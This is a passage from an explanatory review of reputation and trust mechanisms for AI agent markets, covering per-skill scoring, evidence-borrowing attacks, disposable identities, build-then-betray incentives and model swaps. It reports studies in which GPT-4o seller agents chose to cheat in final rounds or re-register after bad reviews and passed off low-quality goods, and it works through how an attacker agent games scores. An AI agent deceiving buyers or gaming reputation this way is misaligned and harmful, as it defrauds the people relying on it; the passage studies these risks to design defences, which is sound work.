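A rank helps a buyer compare providers, but it doesn't show how much is safe to pay them. An attacker that reaches first place can steal whatever the buyer is willing to send. A cap limits that amount, but it doesn't distinguish a careless provider from an excellent one if both can receive $50.

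Suppose a buyer needs a $50 translation. An attacker that has done good work for years can receive up to $60 from this buyer, and an excellent newcomer can receive up to $10. A ranking by flow puts the attacker first, and AgentValve allows the payment to the attacker but blocks the one to the newcomer. If the attacker then cheats, the buyer loses $50 under either system. Once the buyer complains, AgentValve removes 50 units from the routes to the attacker, so this buyer can lose at most $10 more to it, and other honest agents whose routes used the same links can also lose less. Under Anduin, by contrast, the payment counts in the attacker's favour when the buyer's fellow customers ask for a rating.

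For one-cent purchases, the rank matters more, because a single loss is trivial but trying one poor provider after another wastes the buyer's time. For a payment large enough that losing it would hurt the buyer, the cap matters more, even if it turns away some honest sellers. A buyer could use both by choosing a seller from the top of the ranking and then checking how much the network allows it to pay that seller. However, the rank and the cap should not rely on the same evidence. If payments determine both, an attacker that does enough honest work to earn one also gets the other.

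## Does a good score carry over to a new task or a changed agent?

An agent's score reflects its past work. A buyer may want a different kind of work, and the agent's owner may have since replaced the model that did the old work. In either case, the score can mislead even if every record behind it is true and every endorser was honest.

### One score, or one for each skill?

In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Yihan Xia and Taotao Wang tested whether scoring each skill separately leads to better choices than a single overall score. They used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. Fourteen agents, built from four language models and four ways of organising their work, had each attempted the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang sorted the tasks into seven skills by the main app involved.

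Always choosing the agent with the best overall average gave a mean score of 0.743 out of 1, while choosing the best agent for each skill gave 0.784. An agent running on GPT-4 Turbo was best at phone tasks, and two differently organised GPT-4o agents were best at payments and at music.

Some or all of this gain may be luck. Xia and Wang picked the best agent for each skill and scored it on the same results, so the gain could not have been negative. With about 24 tasks per skill, an agent's success rate has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so among several equally good agents, one will look best by chance. The paper's results on other sets of tasks don't establish how much of the gain is luck.

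| Tasks | Results per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain from separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Standard set, difficulty 1 only | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Standard set, difficulty 2 only | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Standard set, difficulty 3 only | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang attribute the differences to the correlation between skills. If agents that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, separate scores add little. But the gain was also larger where there were fewer results per skill, as we would expect if much of it were due to chance.

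### Borrowing evidence from related skills

Separate scores leave less evidence for each one. A designer can compensate by letting results in one skill count a little towards related skills. Let n(j) be the number of tasks that an agent has done in skill j, and o(j) its average score on them. Its estimated ability in skill k is then

estimate(k) = Σ W(k,j) × n(j) × o(j) / Σ W(k,j) × n(j), with both sums over all skills j.

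The weight W is 1 for results in skill k itself, β for results in a related skill, and 0 for the rest. Setting β to 0 keeps the scores for each skill separate, while setting every weight to 1 gives a single overall score.

Xia and Wang tested borrowing in a simulation with 12 agents and four skills. They measured routing loss, the gap between the chosen agent's true ability and the best available. Borrowing helped when agents differed greatly, results were scarce and the related skills really were correlated. With one result per skill, it cut the loss from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage disappeared as results accumulated, and borrowing between uncorrelated skills made the choices slightly worse. A β of 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit. TrustFlow's topic lists involve similar borrowing, because part of a reputation carries over to subjects with similar embeddings.

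### How one easy task can win a hard job

Borrowing scores between tasks also lets an attacker win work it cannot do. In the AppWorld data, scores for note-taking and phone tasks correlated at 0.86, so borrowing between them seemed reasonable. Xia and Wang added an agent with a perfect record in note-taking, no record in phone tasks and no ability to do them. With β = 0.1, the system sent it the phone tasks, and the routing loss rose from 0 to 0.94.

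The attacker does not need a long record. If it has done B note-taking tasks with an average score of o, and no phone tasks, the formula gives

estimate(phone) = (β × B × o) / (β × B) = o.

Both β and B cancel, so one perfect note gives 0.1/0.1 = 1 and 24 perfect notes give 2.4/2.4 = 1. The small weight is meant to make borrowed evidence count for less, but it has no effect here because the agent has no other evidence.

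Several plausible defences fail for this reason or a related one.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Limit how many easy tasks count | No effect, because B cancels |
| Lower β | No effect unless β is zero |
| Borrow only where the data show a correlation | Fails, because the two skills really are correlated |
| Cap the borrowed evidence | No effect at β = 0.1 |
| Flag agents with a perfect record in one skill and none in the other | Finds the attackers, but does not stop them unless the flag triggers some action |
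| Borrow nothing for an agent with no direct evidence | Loss falls from 0.94 to 0 |

An attacker can get round the last rule by attempting a phone task and failing. It then has direct evidence, so borrowing resumes. With 64 perfect notes, its estimate is 6.4/(6.4 + 1), or 0.86, which was enough to win the phone tasks. A second failure lowers the estimate to 0.76, which was too low. Xia and Wang treat this as a serious obstacle, but an attacker has no reason to fail twice, and 64 note-taking tasks may take little effort. An attacker that completes one phone task by luck needs even less, since one success out of one is a perfect direct record.

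Both weaknesses come from taking an average without accounting for how little evidence is behind it. A designer could give every agent one imaginary success and one imaginary failure in each skill, much as AgentRank-UC adjusts its success rates. Xia and Wang did not test this, but the effect can be calculated. An honest agent that averages 0.85 over 24 phone tasks would get an estimate of 0.82. An attacker with one perfect note would get 0.52, and an attacker with one lucky phone task would get 0.67. The attacker would need 37 perfect notes to beat the honest agent. The attack would still be possible, but honest agents new to a skill would get some credit for related work, which they don't get under the stricter rule.

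Scores per skill also ignore how difficult each task was, so an agent could still build its phone record on easy tasks alone.

### When a program can check the result

The scheme has no chains of endorsement, and Xia and Wang argue that it doesn't need them. EigenTrust has to weigh each report by the reporter's standing because a peer can lie about a download. If a program has checked the result of a task, the record is equally good evidence whoever passes it on, though other agents can still help a buyer find records or hide unfavourable ones. The scheme is then limited by the number of results in each skill, and propagating trust between agents cannot add to them.

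This argument holds only if the buyer trusts whoever ran the check. AppWorld applies the same program to every agent, but in a market a seller might choose a checker that favors it, and the buyer would again have to decide whose reports to believe. Propagating trust would then become useful again. Xia and Wang say it is also useful for summaries, translations and other work that no program can check.

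Checks also differ in how much they reveal. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work and giving more weight to recent results and stronger checks. In one example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security tasks. The other has less experience overall, but experts have reviewed its 30 audits and found 85 per cent successful. The proposed system would favour the second agent.

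That seems the right choice, although a success rate based on 30 audits has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. *AgentReputation* presents a design without experiments, and it does not settle how to measure the strength of a check. Buyers can also set their own standards. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's public reputation from the level of trust a particular client requires for a particular task.

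### Discarding a bad name

An accurate record of misconduct is useless if the agent's owner can abandon it by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much this harms a community. In their model, participants meet in random pairs and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name.

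If names are permanent, participants can punish anyone who defected in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But if participants can freely change names, a defector can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious participant would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust convention requires newcomers to cooperate with established participants, who are allowed to defect against them some of the time. Anyone who changes names becomes a newcomer again. If a fraction α of participants is replaced each round, the average payoff is about 1 − α/(2 − α), so at α = 0.1 the loss is about 5 per cent. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where mistakes sometimes happen, no other stable convention can do substantially better.

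Among AI agents, newcomers could pay dues by discounting their early work. These dues deter cheats only if newcomers can't avoid them by buying a good rating. Xiong and colleagues found that on the Base network, a quarter of a cent typically buys enough feedback to give an agent a high rating.

An entry fee, like the one in AgentValve, would replace the dues with money, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can keep out poorer honest participants. They prefer a registrar that gives each person only one name per market. The registrar can use a cryptographic technique called a blind signature to certify a name without seeing it, so it knows who has registered but not under which name. For AI agents, the registrar would have to check owners, because an owner can copy an agent at will. An owner could still borrow other people's identities, though this would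 take some money or effort.

### Building a reputation in order to betray it

A good reputation gives its owner something to lose, but it also attracts business that the owner can steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse this choice mathematically. Let v be the volume of business that an agent handles in each period, f the fee it earns as a share of that volume, and θ the share it could steal. If the agent values income in the next period at δ times income now, a future of honest work at constant volume is worth

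f × v / (1 − δ).

Theft brings in θ × v once. If θ is greater than f/(1 − δ), the temptation to steal grows with the agent's reputation.

With the paper's values of f = 0.06 and θ = 0.7, and δ = 0.9, honest work is worth 0.6v to an agent with volume v, and theft is worth 0.7v. Suppose that starting again costs 0.05, that the largest possible volume is 1, and that reputations change so slowly that a new identity is worth almost nothing. Theft then pays only for agents with a volume above about 0.45, so the most trusted agents have a reason to cheat while the least established stay honest. For a more patient agent, with δ = 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2v and theft never pays.

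Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that has to start again after misconduct with one that keeps its name. Having to start again is the stronger deterrent, because a single fraud can have little effect on a long record. If the latest result counts for 5 per cent of a score, one complete failure lowers a score of 0.95 only to 0.90. An owner who can choose will take whichever option preserves more future business.

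A deposit that grows with the agent's volume can make theft unprofitable. In the example with δ = 0.9, a deposit of a tenth of the volume would do so at every level, if tying up the money costs 3 per cent of the deposit per period. But someone has to decide when an agent has forfeited its deposit. Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits reduce the effort honest agents put into quality, because they make additional business less profitable.

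There is some evidence that AI agents notice such opportunities. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told sellers running on GPT-4o to maximise profit in a simulated market. During the simulation, they asked the sellers hypothetical questions, each with two possible answers.

| Plan offered to the seller | Sellers choosing it |
|---|---|
| Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
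| Take a new identity after many bad reviews | 63% |
| Sell low quality while buyers have no information about the seller | 43% |
| Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Cheat before ratings become visible | 16% |

These are answers to leading questions, and cutting prices is not itself dishonest. In the market itself, sellers passed off low-quality goods as high-quality in about 13 per cent of sales. But buyers had so much money that every item sold whatever the seller's rating, so this does not show that reputation fails to deter cheating. Human sellers show a similar pattern. Lei and colleagues cite a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left the site.

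When sellers could back their claims with a deposit, the share of such sales fell to 3 per cent. A cheat earned $6 on an item that would have earned $4 honestly, but lost $8 if the buyer successfully challenged the guaranteed claim. Cheating on a guaranteed item therefore pays less than honesty if the chance of a successful challenge is above one in four. This deterrent also works in the last round, when a reputation has no further value.

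### The same name, a different agent

An agent can also become worse without anyone intending to cheat. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an owner replaces only the language model. Three models were given the same persona, the same invented memories of resisting pressure at work, and the same 96 multiple-choice cases from 12 regulated fields. In many of the cases, someone pressed the agent to break a rule.

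Over 5,760 runs, swapping the agent's model significantly changed how often it followed the rules for some pairs of models but not for others. Asking the agent beforehand would not have revealed the difference, because every model had promised to comply. The persona and memories made one model much more compliant and barely affected the other two. The test covers obedience to rules rather than skill, but it shows that an owner cannot assume an agent's stored instructions and memories will preserve its behaviour when its model changes.

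Undoing a change may not restore the old agent either. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent accumulated memories while its instructions told it to be quick and decisive. When the researcher restored the original, more cautious instructions but kept the memories, the agent did not return to its earlier behaviour. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports agents that resumed work apparently as normal but identified themselves as the underlying model instead of the persona their owner had set up.

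Whether an agent counts as the same after such changes depends on why we ask. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats the model and server as replaceable. This definition suits a user who wants an assistant to continue unfinished work. But a buyer who relies on a reputation needs the agent's behaviour to stay the same, and Kang and colleagues' results show that it may not.

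An agent also keeps its record when its owner sells its ERC-8004 token. Gatta and colleagues point out that the registry identifies the token but not the person or company economically responsible for it. Under a recursive score, the buyer of a high-scoring agent gains the power to raise other agents' scores, even if the buyer has never shown good judgement.

### How much should old evidence count?

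A reputation system can give older results less weight. In AgentRank-UC, this made scores respond faster to a decline but also made them less stable. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 95 per cent of 100 jobs, then switches to a new model and succeeds in only half. The table shows how soon its expected score would fall below 80 per cent, and how much an unchanged agent's score would typically vary by chance.

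| Treatment of old results | Jobs until the score falls below 80% | Typical random error for an unchanged agent |
|---|---|---|
| They never fade | 51 | 2 points |
| They lose half their weight every 16 jobs | 10 | 3 points |
| They lose half their weight every 4 jobs | 3 | 6 points |

Fading also weakens the deterrent against betrayal, because a record that soon fades is worth less to its owner and evidence of fraud fades too. A market could let ordinary results fade but keep proven fraud on record permanently. That would give a cheat more reason to take a new name, so the permanent record should be tied to the owner.

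Probation for newcomers addresses a different risk. Chishti and colleagues suggest higher deposits, demonstration tasks, or early work in a restricted environment where mistakes do little harm. Friedman and Resnick found that starting with low stakes wastes more than letting established participants profit from newcomers. In their game, a one-sided defection still produces a total payoff of 1, while mutual defection produces nothing. But their participants differ only in conduct, so the model leaves out the value of small early jobs in showing buyers whether an agent is competent. Such jobs offer little protection against an owner who is willing to behave well until a large job arrives.

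Starting a new record for each version would solve the problem of changed models, but every update would turn a proven agent into a newcomer. A compromise is to treat the old version's record as evidence from a related skill. However low the weight on old results, though, a new version with no results of its own would inherit the old score in full, because the weight again cancels out. Adding the imaginary success and failure avoids this. If the old version succeeded in 95 of 100 jobs and each counts for a tenth, the new version starts at 0.88. After 20 jobs of its own, half of them failures, its score falls to 0.64, whereas a single record covering both versions would still give 0.88.

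The right weight depends on which model replaces which, so the market would have to test it. It could use Kang and colleagues' method, which runs the old agent twice on the same cases to measure ordinary variation, then runs the new one and looks for a larger difference. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes a written specification of an agent's identity that records its versions and who may change them. Such records depend on owners reporting every change, including changes they may not know about. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed considerably between versions of the same service.

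A market could therefore keep the record of competence with the version and the record of honesty with the owner. An updated agent would have to earn a new competence record, but the update would not erase a past fraud, and an honest owner would not have to rebuild all its trust. The market would need a registrar to identify owners and detect when an agent, or the company behind it, changes ownership.
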